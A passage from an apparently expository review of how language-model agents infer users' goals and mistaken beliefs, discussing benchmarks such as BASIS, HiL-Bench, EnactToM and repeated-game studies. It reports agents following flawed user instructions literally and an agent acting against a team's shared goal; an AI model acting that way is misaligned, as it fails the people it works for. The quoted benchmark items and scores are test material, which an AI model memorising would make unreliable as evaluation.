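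Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person's favourite is either Japanese or Chinese, with probability 0.5 each. The language model estimates that someone who prefers Japanese would walk past the Chinese restaurant with probability 0.9, and someone who prefers Chinese with probability 0.1. After the person walks past, the probability that they prefer Japanese is 0.9. Turning back from a closed restaurant is equally likely under either preference, so the probability stays at 0.9. If the restaurant had been open, someone who prefers Japanese would have been very unlikely to turn back, say with probability 0.02, compared with 0.9 for someone who prefers Chinese, and the probability that the person prefers Japanese would have fallen to 0.17.

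The experiment used GPT-4o with 20 candidate preferences, each starting at a probability of 5%. LAIP assigned the correct preference a probability of 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. When GPT-4o gave the probabilities directly, the correct preference fell to 1.2% in the closed case, even though it explained the walk.

Gelpí and colleagues then varied who did which job. They used ten walks and compared the answers with those of an ideal Bayesian observer they had programmed. The table shows the correlations for four of the seven models.

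| | Program updates | Model updates | All steps in one prompt | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 |

GPT-3.5 made useful estimates of what people would do but couldn't combine them. GPT-4o could do the arithmetic itself, so the program didn't help with that, but GPT-4o needed someone to set out the steps.

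On the goal questions of MMToM-QA, LAIP raised GPT-4's score from 34% to 67.5%, using only the text. Jin and colleagues' Bayesian system reached 61.7% under the same conditions. More than half of LAIP's improvement came from the updated-belief questions, where the score rose from 2.7% to 80.4%. This makes sense because LAIP has the model consider what someone who wanted the chips would do on finding them, and that person would be unlikely to close the cabinet. On the false-belief questions, LAIP scored 46.6%, which is no better than guessing.

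### Writing down a rational agent

LAIP still relies on the language model to predict what people would do. In LIRAS, which Ying and colleagues tested on the key-and-gem grids, the language model writes a formal description of the situation, and a planner uses it to predict people's actions, assuming that people are roughly efficient. Where relevant, the description also includes what the person can see and how much effort each action takes.

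Ying and colleagues also tried LIRAS on two older experiments from cognitive science. In one, which is similar to the restaurant task, a student walks across a campus to choose a food truck, and some of the trucks are out of sight. LIRAS's ratings correlated with people's at 0.80 for the student's beliefs and 0.75 for their desires, compared with 0.52 and 0.45 for OpenAI's o3. In the other, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and may stop to collect packages. LIRAS's correlation with people was 0.87 for the value of the packages, compared with 0.33 for o3, but o3 was slightly ahead on how hard the terrain was to cross, at 0.80 to 0.75.

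As on the grids, LIRAS did much worse without the planner. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to answer the questions from its own descriptions, the correlations fell to between −0.08 and 0.20. Gemini's descriptions of a rational agent were good enough for a planner to use, but the model couldn't work out what such an agent's behaviour implied.

LIRAS more reliably ensures that the inference accounts for action costs, but someone has to state the rules explicitly, and the situation has to fit a formal language that can't handle continuous space. LAIP can deal with looser situations. In one, a colleague sees what Alice eats for lunch on four occasions, including one in a small town that has only fast food and one when she is ill. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37% to the two cuisines she liked, Thai and Indian, because her other meals had reflected a lack of choice. Direct prompting gave them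 5%. A planner for Alice's lunches would be hard to write, but LAIP's judgments about what she would do can rest on everyday associations alone.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two. Its method selects which mental states to represent for each question, such as beliefs as well as goals, and a language model estimates all the probabilities. With GPT-4o, it answered 75.5% of all MMToM-QA questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4o alone.

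### Crediting the model or the system

The best recent result on MMToM-QA shows how much the procedure around a model can improve its score. Liao and colleagues built a system that records what each person could have seen or heard and uses that record to adjust the scores inside a Bayesian procedure. The system raised GPT-5.4's score on the goal questions from 49.7% to 91.3%, slightly above the human score of 88.5%. It raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 44.7% to 78%.

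The 91.3% is the combined system's score, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 compares goals this way when someone simply asks it for help. It does suggest that GPT-5.4 can make many of the smaller judgements the comparison requires, so its low score on direct questions probably isn't due to ignorance of how people behave. Someone building an assistant can use the combined system without knowing how much each part contributes.

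When a model answers directly, the result is entirely its own, but its method is hidden. GPT-OSS could have reached 99% in Blocks World by simulating the moves, comparing plans, or both. Its explanations mention matching facts, but it wrote them after giving its scores, and they may not describe how it chose those scores. We know that LAIP and LIRAS weigh each goal against the person's actions, because the researchers built that step in.

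## Requests based on a user's mistaken belief

In the key-and-gem grids, the principal sees the whole map, but people who use coding agents and chat assistants often see much less of their situation. They may ask clearly for something that won't help, because they are wrong about the facts.

In an example from *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user runs a Python program, gets a "module not found" error and asks the agent to reinstall the missing package. The package is already installed, but a computer can have several Python environments, each with its own packages, and the program is running in one that lacks it. If the agent repeats the installation, the error will come back. The agent has to check which environment is active and switch to the one that has the package.

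This instruction is complete and unambiguous, but following it would serve the user's goal, a working program, only if the user's belief were true. An agent could notice this by asking why the user wants a reinstall. It could also find the right fix without thinking about the user, since experienced programmers know that this error often comes from using the wrong environment and would check for that no matter who asked.

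### How BASIS creates mistaken users

BASIS contains 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about education, 100 about software and 70 about culture. The researchers took the true situation and the user's background from existing datasets. A language model then wrote the user's observation, mistaken belief and request. They told the model to make the observation fit both the true situation and the mistaken belief, and to write a request of fewer than ten words that would make sense if the belief were true.

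In one of the culture cases, a Western home cook is making Chinese hot pot and wants to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water to make the broth. Sesame paste is for dipping and won't dissolve. The model InternLM accepted the cook's premise and suggested adding egg yolk or starch. GPT-5 told the cook that the paste isn't a soup base.

A language model also wrote a ten-turn history for each case. In it, the user keeps acting on the mistaken belief, the environment responds according to the facts, and the user takes each failure as a reason to try harder. The cook, for example, adds soy sauce to the watery broth. GPT-5.2 rated the cases for consistency and realism, and the researchers discarded any that were still not good enough after five rounds of revision.

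The model under test reads the observation, the request and zero, five or ten turns of the history. Ruan and colleagues compare two conditions:

- In the *separate* condition, the model describes the user's belief, the user's background and a solution in three independent calls. The call for a solution doesn't mention beliefs, and the model can't see its other two answers.
- In the *guided* condition, the model has to infer the belief and background first and use them in its solution, all in one call. This resembles FISER, which had the agent identify the object before planning how to fetch it.

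To score the answers, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a checklist of facts for each case, and Qwen3.8-27B marked each fact as present or absent. A solution that covers half of its checklist scores 50. The table shows the average solution score across the four domains, with each domain weighted equally.

| | Separate, no history | Guided, no history | Guided, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
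| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Solutions were better in the guided condition for 22 of the 24 combinations of model and domain. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 13.0 points on average and Qwen3.8-27B gained 11.6, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained about 5 each. The models could evidently give better solutions than they did when simply asked to help.

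The history helped much more than the guidance did, but each failed attempt in it is also evidence of what is wrong, which a model can use without considering what the user thinks. With ten turns of history, GPT-5.6-Sol's solution score rose by 31 points and its score for describing the user's belief rose by only 14. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better diagnosis of the problem.

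### Longer reasoning, altered beliefs and training

To check whether the guided prompt helped only by making the models reason more, the researchers also tried a generic chain-of-thought prompt that doesn't mention the user's mind. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.0 with this prompt and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7, each less than two points above its score in the separate condition. So the guided prompt's gain came from something more specific than an instruction to reason.

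In another experiment, the researchers supplied the belief and background instead of having the models infer them. Correct descriptions generally improved the solutions, while descriptions taken at random from other cases made the solutions worse on average for every model. This shows that the content of the description matters, not just its presence.

This doesn't show that the models work out the user's belief when nobody supplies it. A random description may also do harm just because it is irrelevant, as when a model repairing a database reads about a cook's ideas on sesame paste. A closer control would give the user a different mistaken belief about the same problem, such as that the package is out of date. The correct description is also a clue to the answer, because the user's belief is false in every case and a model that knows the belief can rule out one explanation.

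Finally, Ruan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-8B on 6,522 further cases. The solution counted for 40% of the reward, the belief and the background for 25% each, and the format for 10%. With ten turns of history, solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in every domain. The score for culture rose from 24.8 to 33.8 even though the training set included no culture cases, so some of what the model learned carries over to unfamiliar subjects.

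In one software case, a developer finds that a database tool rejects the connection for lack of a valid certificate, and asks the agent to change how the tool reads the paths to the certificate files. Both the original model and the trained one described the developer's belief correctly. The original model then adopted that belief as its own diagnosis, while the trained model recognised that the certificate settings never reached the tool. Here, training seems to have made the model less willing to assume that the user was right, rather than better at inferring what the user believed. That is useful when every user is wrong, as in the training set. The researchers picked this case afterwards as a clear contrast, so it can't show how often this happens.

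### Keeping track of what someone has seen

Telling a model to work out someone's mental state first doesn't always help. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) tested a prompt that asks the model to organise its reasoning around the person's surroundings, observations, beliefs, goals and actions. Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, including MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 51.9% to 37.8%.

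UserHarness does most of this bookkeeping for the model. It divides the story into events and, after each one, works out what every character could have observed. It then updates the beliefs of only the characters who saw or heard the event, and predicts what characters will do from their beliefs and goals. An answer is wrong if it requires a character to know something they had no way of learning.

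With UserHarness, GPT-5.4 averaged 95.6% and the much smaller Qwen3-14B averaged 95.0%, up from 45.9%. The highest average was 95.9%, with Claude Opus. Since the weak and strong models scored within a point of each other, the rules probably account for most of the accuracy. These rules suit stories that mention every relevant event. The user with the missing module may never say where they installed it, and an agent would have to find out before it could apply the rules. Qian and colleagues also tested only whether the system answers questions correctly, not whether it helps anyone.

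### A test in which the user is always wrong

Every BASIS user has a mistaken belief, so an agent isn't penalized for contradicting everyone, though in practice this would annoy users who are right. The guided prompt may also hint that the user is mistaken. An agent told to work out what a user believes may well suspect that the belief is false, and that suspicion could improve its solution even if it infers the belief poorly. The chain-of-thought comparison doesn't rule this out, because the generic prompt contains no such hint. The experiment lacks a control prompt that warns of a possible mistake without asking for the user's belief.

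*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, adds a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from existing benchmarks. For example, the user might guess the wrong cause of a bug. The original tasks serve as a comparison, and in the coding tasks, software tests determine whether the agent succeeded.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67% to 36% when the user made a wrong suggestion, a relative loss of 47%. A general warning about such suggestions reduced the loss to 18%. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the loss was 11% with or without the warning. A warning alone can therefore help a lot on some tasks, and it could account for part of the gain in BASIS.

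Wu and colleagues also told agents to always follow the wrong suggestion on SWE-bench Verified. The agents still solved between 50% and 61% of the tasks, because they ran tests and corrected themselves. An agent that can check its work may solve a task despite the user's mistake, without representing that mistake as the user's belief. In BASIS, the model writes a single answer and can't run anything, so it has to find the mistake by reasoning alone.

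The scoring in BASIS raises further doubts because the instructions for writing the checklists require an answer to explicitly refute the user's misconception. An answer that tells the user to switch environments would get the program running, but it could lose marks if it doesn't add that the package was there all along. A model that has just described the user's belief is more likely to correct it, so some of the gain in the guided condition may reflect fuller explanations rather than better repairs.

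Human experts agreed with the judge's marks 83% to 87% of the time on a sample of 300 answers. They used the same checklists, so their agreement supports the marking but not the choice of what to mark. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models tested, but favouritism towards its own answers can't explain the main result, since GPT-5.6-Sol gained more from the guidance. Gemini 3.8 Flash's lead without history is slightly more suspect, because an earlier Gemini model wrote the checklists.

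### Mistaken requests in real coding sessions

To find out how common such requests are, Ruan and colleagues took a random sample of 100 sessions with more than eight turns from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). This dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions of real work with coding agents, from open-source developers who had agreed to have them logged. Experienced software engineers compared the user's instruction with what the task really required.

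They judged 53 of the instructions complete and correct. Of the other 47, 24 were incomplete, 14 were incorrect and 9 were both. Only 23 of the 100 instructions therefore contained anything false, so the 47% figure is not the share of users with mistaken beliefs. The annotators attributed 25 of the 47 flawed instructions to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to the user's preferences, experience or expertise.

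Following the user's instruction literally would not have finished the job in any of the 47 sessions, but the agents did this in 22 of them. In 16, they asked a question but stayed within the user's mistaken framing. They recognised the problem and adapted to it in only 9 (19.1%). With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 10% to 33%. Long sessions may also contain more flawed instructions than short ones, because a request that goes well needs fewer turns.

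In the full collection, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half of their prompts. The second figure doesn't measure how often Claude Code should have asked, because some objections concern ordinary bugs that no question would have prevented, and developers who choose to publish their sessions may be unusually demanding.

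### When an agent should ask

The 16 sessions with questions show that asking isn't enough. If the agent asks the user with the missing module which version to reinstall, it has accepted the user's mistake. It could ask a better question, such as which environment is active, but the user may not be able to answer that either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines clarifying questions about software tasks and finds that users can more easily answer questions about behaviour they can observe. This user could probably report which command they typed, and an agent with access to the computer could check for itself instead of asking.

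Other information is available only from the user. In an example from *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024), the user asks for the best yoga class in "my city" without naming the city. If nothing else reveals where the user lives, the agent has to ask.

Between these extremes, the decision depends on how sure the agent is. Suppose that doing the wrong thing wastes ten minutes, and that asking a question takes one minute and always reveals the right action. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting at once wastes 10 × (1 − *p*) minutes on average, so asking is better whenever *p* is below 0.9.

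If agents can't ask questions, one that confidently infers the goal and one that makes a lucky guess may choose the same action and get the same score, so the test can't distinguish them. This affects BASIS most when there is no history, because the observation is then supposed to fit more than one explanation. A model may do everything right and still have to guess, as in HandMeThat's unresolvable level.

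*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes asking questions part of the task. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. They chose gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing. Most gaps become apparent only once the agent has started work. The agent can then question a simulated human, who answers only if the question is about one of the gaps.

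The table shows the percentage of tasks an agent solved in at least one of three attempts, first when it had all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asked about successfully, and *precision* is the share of its questions that were about a gap.

| | Full information | Has to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91 | 39 | 61 | 54 |
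| GPT-5.4, databases | 86 | 17 | 23 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69 | 9 | 35 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67 | 1 | 27 | 52 |

The success rates fall so steeply partly because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. An agent with a 60% chance of filling each of four gaps would fill all four only 13% of the time. Recall is therefore a better measure of how often the agents recognise that they need help. By that measure, GPT-5.4 missed more than 70% of the gaps in both kinds of task.

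An agent could raise its recall by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues discourage this by scoring agents on Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in experiments for *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models merely prompted to ask either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

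How often an agent asks also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives a language model its tools and manages what it sees, so a low rate of asking can't be attributed to the model alone. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined five models with four harnesses. On tasks with unclear or missing information, agents using a harness called NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three.

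In the same test, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full information, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. These last figures are weak evidence about goal inference. In one task with a missing goal, the request names a file but not what the agent should produce from it, so the agent has almost nothing from which to infer the goal. Agents that stopped to ask got no reply, so even a sensible question could end in failure. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised success with a missing goal to 36.6%.

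A fair test of whether an agent knows when to ask also needs cases in which it should go ahead. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each unclear scenario with a similar one in which the agent should act. BASIS could do the same by adding cases in which the user asks for a reinstall because the package really is missing. An agent that has only learned to distrust requests would then do badly on half the cases.

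### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

An agent won't ask a question if it sees no problem. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) studies this situation in recorded conversations between people, where one person guides another along a route but their maps differ slightly. If the guide's map shows two landmarks with the same name and the follower's shows only one, the guide may mean the landmark missing from the follower's map. The follower then thinks of the other one, and both carry on believing they agree.

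For each mention of a landmark, the researchers record four things: which landmark the speaker means, which one the listener understands, which one the speaker thinks the listener understands, and which one the listener thinks the speaker means. Existing annotations supply the first two, and GPT-5 infers the other two from the maps and the conversation. The system detected 65% of the misunderstandings in the test conversations, and 26% without the part that relies on what each person thinks the other believes.

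The definitions complicate this apparently strong evidence that tracking such beliefs matters. In every misunderstanding of this kind, the speaker and listener have different landmarks in mind, so comparing the first two entries should reveal it. The system needs beliefs about beliefs to tell whether anyone has noticed. Some of the drop may therefore depend on which part of the system is credited with a detection. Unlike either participant, the system also has both maps, and GPT-5 could sometimes use later parts of the conversation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may rely on verbal cues associated with misunderstanding rather than on perspective-taking.

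Zhu and colleagues also trained models to decide when to step in, using only what one participant could know. Stepping in was appropriate in 120 of the 278 test cases. The two best-behaved models had F1 scores of about 0.42, calculated from recall and precision as in Ask-F1. A third model scored 0.60 by stepping in every time, which gave it perfect recall but only 43% precision. The researchers rightly treat this model as a failure, because it stepped in even in the 158 cases where there was nothing to correct.

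## Reporting what a partner knows and acting on it

Most theory-of-mind tests for language models only ask the model to describe or predict someone else, but an agent that notices a misunderstanding also has to act on it. Riemer and colleagues call most existing tests "broken" because a model may predict a partner correctly and then ignore the prediction when it acts. They want researchers to pair models with different partners and score what the models do.

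### Predicting a move and choosing a reply

In their own experiments, a model plays 100 rounds of a small game with one partner. Rock, Paper, Scissors is purely competitive, Battle of the Sexes rewards coordination, and the Prisoner's Dilemma mixes cooperation and conflict. In the main experiments the partner plays the same move every round, so the model has very little to infer about it.

The model predicts the partner's move in one prompt and chooses its own in another. The researchers score the choices by *regret*, the number of points per round by which the model falls short of the best strategy against that partner. They also calculate what the regret would have been if the model had always played the best reply to its own prediction. The table gives results for Rock, Paper, Scissors, where a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1.

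| | Correct predictions (%) | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning algorithm | 97.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Choosing at random gives a regret of 1, so Llama 2 70B gained almost nothing from predicting 97% of the moves. The simple algorithm, which keeps a table of what has happened so far and contains no language model, beat every model in the results table except the distilled DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

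Playing Battle of the Sexes is closer to helping someone, because both players do better if they coordinate. The prompt calls the moves J and F. If both players choose J, the model gets 10 points and the partner gets 7, and if both choose F, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Suppose the partner has chosen F in all twenty rounds so far, and the model correctly predicts F again. Its best reply is F, which earns 7 points. If it plays J, it gets nothing, and its regret for that round is 7.

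Mixtral predicted 97.3% of the moves correctly in this game, yet it lost an average of 2.06 points per round. Each mismatch loses it 7 or 10 points, so it must have failed to match its partner in roughly a quarter of the rounds. If it had followed its own predictions, it would have lost an average of 0.22 points per round.

### When the model already has the answer

An obvious remedy is to put the prediction into the prompt that asks for a move. For Mixtral, this left the loss in Battle of the Sexes at 2.08 points. Riemer and colleagues then gave the newer Llama 3 70B the partner's actual next move. The model still lost 1.34 points per round, compared with 0.21 for the simple algorithm, which learned only by playing. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, when this prompt left out the history of play, regret was 1.28, worse than choosing at random.

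These results support the claim that good prediction needn't lead to good play, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack theory of mind. When the prompt states the partner's next move, the model only has to look up which reply earns the most, without inferring anything about the partner. Riemer and colleagues themselves suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over such long prompts, which can describe up to 99 earlier rounds.

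It is also doubtful how much the models knew about their partners. Mixtral's 96.7% accuracy comes from a prompt that lists the earlier rounds and stops just before the partner's next move. Language models learn in training to continue repetitive text, so Mixtral could have made these predictions without considering the partner. Its accuracy fell to 59.6% when the prompt was phrased as a question, and to 33.5%, no better than guessing, when the prompt also included a request for reasoning. With reasoning, Mixtral acted better than its predictions would have led it to, with a regret of 0.65 instead of 1.00.

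The distilled DeepSeek-R1 shows both patterns. It played Rock, Paper, Scissors almost perfectly against a partner that always made the same move, but predicted only 64% of the moves. Riemer and colleagues also tested it in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner using a form of tit for tat, a strategy of copying the other player's last move. It predicted 88.9% of that partner's moves but lost 4.79 points per round, when it would have lost only 0.95 by following its predictions.

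*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible reasons why a model might predict its partner well but act badly. The model may lack the ability to use what it knows about the partner. It may have the ability but use it only when the prompt calls for it, which would fit the gains in BASIS when models had to describe the user's belief before solving the problem. Or it may represent the partner's state of mind in a way that doesn't affect its choice of action. Llama 3's results suggest another, simpler reason, which is that a model can know exactly what its partner will do and still be bad at working out the best reply.

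Later studies find a less consistent gap. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the beliefs that models report with the moves they choose. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappears in games with two possible moves but returns in games with three. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) finds that, in most games, the model was more likely to choose the best move when it identified the opponent correctly. Correct identification mattered most when the best move was to cooperate, because the model tended to defect when it was unsure.

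That tendency can also make the model misjudge its opponent. If the model defects against a tit-for-tat player, the player defects back. As these rounds accumulate, the model increasingly mistakes the player for one who always defects. It misjudged the opponent in almost half of the tit-for-tat rounds. A tester can't cleanly separate what the model knows from how it acts in such a game, because the model's moves produce the evidence it learns from.

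### Private information in a shared house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question in a simulated house, where agents need each other's information to finish a task. Most of the 300 tasks involve three agents. Each agent has private information, such as where an object belongs, and can't enter some rooms. Messages are limited, and in more than half of the tasks some agents can't contact each other directly.

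In one task, the agents have to put a picture frame on the correct cabinet. Agent 0 knows which one but can't enter the kitchen, where the cabinet is. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in the closet but can't go in there. Agent 2 can enter both rooms but knows neither fact. Agent 0 should pass on the cabinet's number at once, but it spends 15 turns on other things. Meanwhile, Agent 1 guesses and sends Agent 2 to the wrong cabinet. Agent 0 sends the number only when the run is almost over.

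Many tasks involve *nested knowledge*, which is knowledge about what someone else knows. Juneja and colleagues write K_B(p) for "B knows that p", where p might be "the bowl is on the table". B knows this if it has seen the bowl there or heard about it from another agent. K_A(K_B(p)) means that A knows that B knows p. Without that knowledge, A might use one of its few messages to tell B something B already knows. The tasks go up to three levels, where C has to know that A knows that B knows p.

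The researchers also need to rule out tasks that are hard for other reasons, such as needing an object that nobody can reach. They run each task with all the secrets shared among the agents and reject it if the agents still fail. When they left out this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. Passing the check shows that the agents can handle the physical work, but it doesn't quite isolate theory of mind, because sharing the secrets also removes the work of routing messages and fitting them into a limited number of turns.

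Juneja and colleagues then measure the agents in two ways on the same task. The agents complete the task if every object ends up in the required place or state. After the run, they answer questions about what others know, such as what Agent 2 would report about whether a cabinet is open.

Each model attempted each task three times. None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three runs. The table shows the percentage of individual runs in which a model completed the task or passed the belief questions.

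| | Standard: task | Standard: beliefs | Hard: task | Hard: beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

The belief scores on the hard tasks average 45.0%. The paper's introduction gives this as the maximum, but Gemini-Pro reached 63.3%. The abstract compares the average with the 0% for task completion, but only the 0% requires success in all three runs. The models average 16% on belief and 0% on completion if both measures require this, and 45.0% and 5% if neither does. Either way, they did much better on the belief questions. The 0% adds little information, because a model that succeeds in fewer than one run in ten will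 hardly ever succeed three times in a row.

Another experiment supports the view that the agents struggle to decide what to tell whom. The private information normally contains facts but no advice on coordination. When Juneja and colleagues allowed it to include instructions such as whom to ask and where to relay the answer, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

They also examined 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to problems of this kind, but some of those judgements are questionable. In eight, an agent did its physical job but never told the teammate who needed to know. Only the physical goals count towards completing a task, so this silence alone couldn't have caused the failure. In another example, the shared goal was an open fridge, but one agent had a private goal of a closed fridge and closed it. That agent may have understood its teammates and preferred its own goal.

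### How the choice of tasks affects the gap

On the standard tasks, the average gap between the two measures nearly disappears, with task completion at 18.7% and the belief score at 19.1% across the seven models. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of its runs but passed the belief questions in only 27.5%, and Gemini-Flash had an even larger gap in the same direction. Only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini did clearly better on the belief questions. Three models had missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures, but the averages for the other four are also close (27.9% and 26.7%).

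The hard tasks look different partly because of how Juneja and colleagues made them. A coding agent writes each new task after seeing examples of earlier ones. Tasks that a group of current models had failed made up 80% of these examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. The researchers also describe a filter that normally keeps a task only if the target model fails it with private information but succeeds with shared information.

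Selecting tasks in this way can create a gap between belief scores and task completion where none existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes half of all tasks and passes the belief questions on half, and that the two results are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the tasks that the model failed, the model's completion rate drops to 0% while its belief score stays at 50%. In practice, the effect would be smaller, because a new run of the same task might succeed and other models might fail different tasks.

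Selection doesn't explain everything in the table. The standard tasks went through much the same selection process, and all seven models' belief scores rose on the hard tasks, from an average of 19.1% to 45.0%. If the hard tasks mainly demanded more reasoning about what others know, the belief questions should have become harder too. They were probably easier, so the two sets differ in their questions as well as their tasks. The samples are also small, since the percentages are consistent with about 40 tasks from each full set of 150.

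EnactToM therefore shows that a belief score can't replace a measure of what an agent does, but not that language models generally know more about their partners than they can use. To measure such a gap, a tester would have to choose the tasks without looking at either score and ask belief questions that cover exactly the knowledge the right action requires. Timing also matters, because an agent answers the questions after the run and may have learned the relevant fact too late to act on it.

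### Predicting what someone says next

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap, using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the best description of a speaker's mental state from four options. In the other, it is given only a description of the speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, and must pick the continuation that fits. GPT-5 was right 93% to 95% of the time on the first task and 15% to 17% on the second.

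Yadav and colleagues call the second task functional theory of mind, but the model still only predicts what other people will do. It has no partner and takes no action that could help or harm anyone. By Riemer and colleagues' definitions, both tasks measure literal theory of mind.

A model that couldn't use the descriptions at all should score about 25% by guessing, so something must have drawn GPT-5 to the wrong options when it scored lower. GPT-4o wrote these options to resemble the right one, and they may match a tidy description of a mental state better than a real conversation does. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with unrelated continuations, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%, but it could then often find the answer from the topic alone.

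The original task is solvable. A professional counsellor got all 20 items in a sample right, and a co-author with expertise in coding dialogue got 16. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 80% and 87% on the full set, so at least one language model can do it well too.

### Cooking with people

All these tests are more about a partner's knowledge or strategy than a hidden goal. In the repeated games, the model knows what each outcome is worth to the partner and has to learn how the partner plays. In EnactToM, the agents mostly work towards a shared goal and lack facts about the house, although half of the tasks add private objectives. A model could do well on either kind of test without being able to tell which gem a principal wants.

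A study with human partners comes a little closer. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people made burgers with an agent in a simulated kitchen. Both players can see the orders, the ingredients and each other's movements, so both know the final goal. But the burgers share ingredients, so a player who fetches bread could be working on any of them.

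The agent ran on GPT-4o mini. In one version, a theory-of-mind module regularly reviewed the game, described the person's habits and plans in a short text, and suggested how the agent should adapt. The other version lacked this module. Each participant played three games with each version without knowing how the versions differed, and 68 people provided usable data.

The module made no significant difference to the team's score. Among people who couldn't exchange messages with the agent, the best score averaged 181 with the module and 177 without it. Among people who could send messages but not receive them, it averaged 169 with the module and 176 without it. Participants still felt that the agent with the module understood them better, although the effect was fairly small.

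The version without the module could still review the game and consider how to coordinate with the person, so the comparison tests only the value of an extra step, not whether understanding a partner is useful in the kitchen. That step ran only once every 75 time steps in a game of 500, while people could adapt to the agent at any time. If the person makes up for the agent's mistakes, the team's score may not reflect them.

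Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested both versions with a fixed computer-controlled partner. Scores averaged 136 with the module and 115.5 without it. The researchers call this improvement significant, but each version played only ten games, and the scores varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.12 on a standard t-test).

Participants mostly judged the agent's understanding of them by how well it coordinated with them, for example by whether it avoided jobs they were already doing. An agent could appear to understand them by following a simple rule, such as always picking a job that nobody has started.

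## Behavioural tests for shortcuts

Simple rules can work in the red-key scene as well as in the kitchen. An agent that brings the western key may have inferred the principal's goal, or it may have used one of these shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Match the words of the instruction to the map | The same answer wherever the principal walks |
| Take the nearest key of the right colour | Mistakes when the principal needs one further away |
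| Extend the principal's direction of travel | Mistakes when the principal has to make a detour |
| Follow an everyday script, such as "people who stop at a door want it open" | Mistakes when the principal does something unusual |
| Copy a solved example in the prompt | Different answers when the examples change |
| Recall a published item | Lower scores on new items that are no harder |

A shortcut works because it usually gives the same answer as a real inference, so to tell them apart, a tester needs scenes where the two give different answers.

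### Altered false-belief stories

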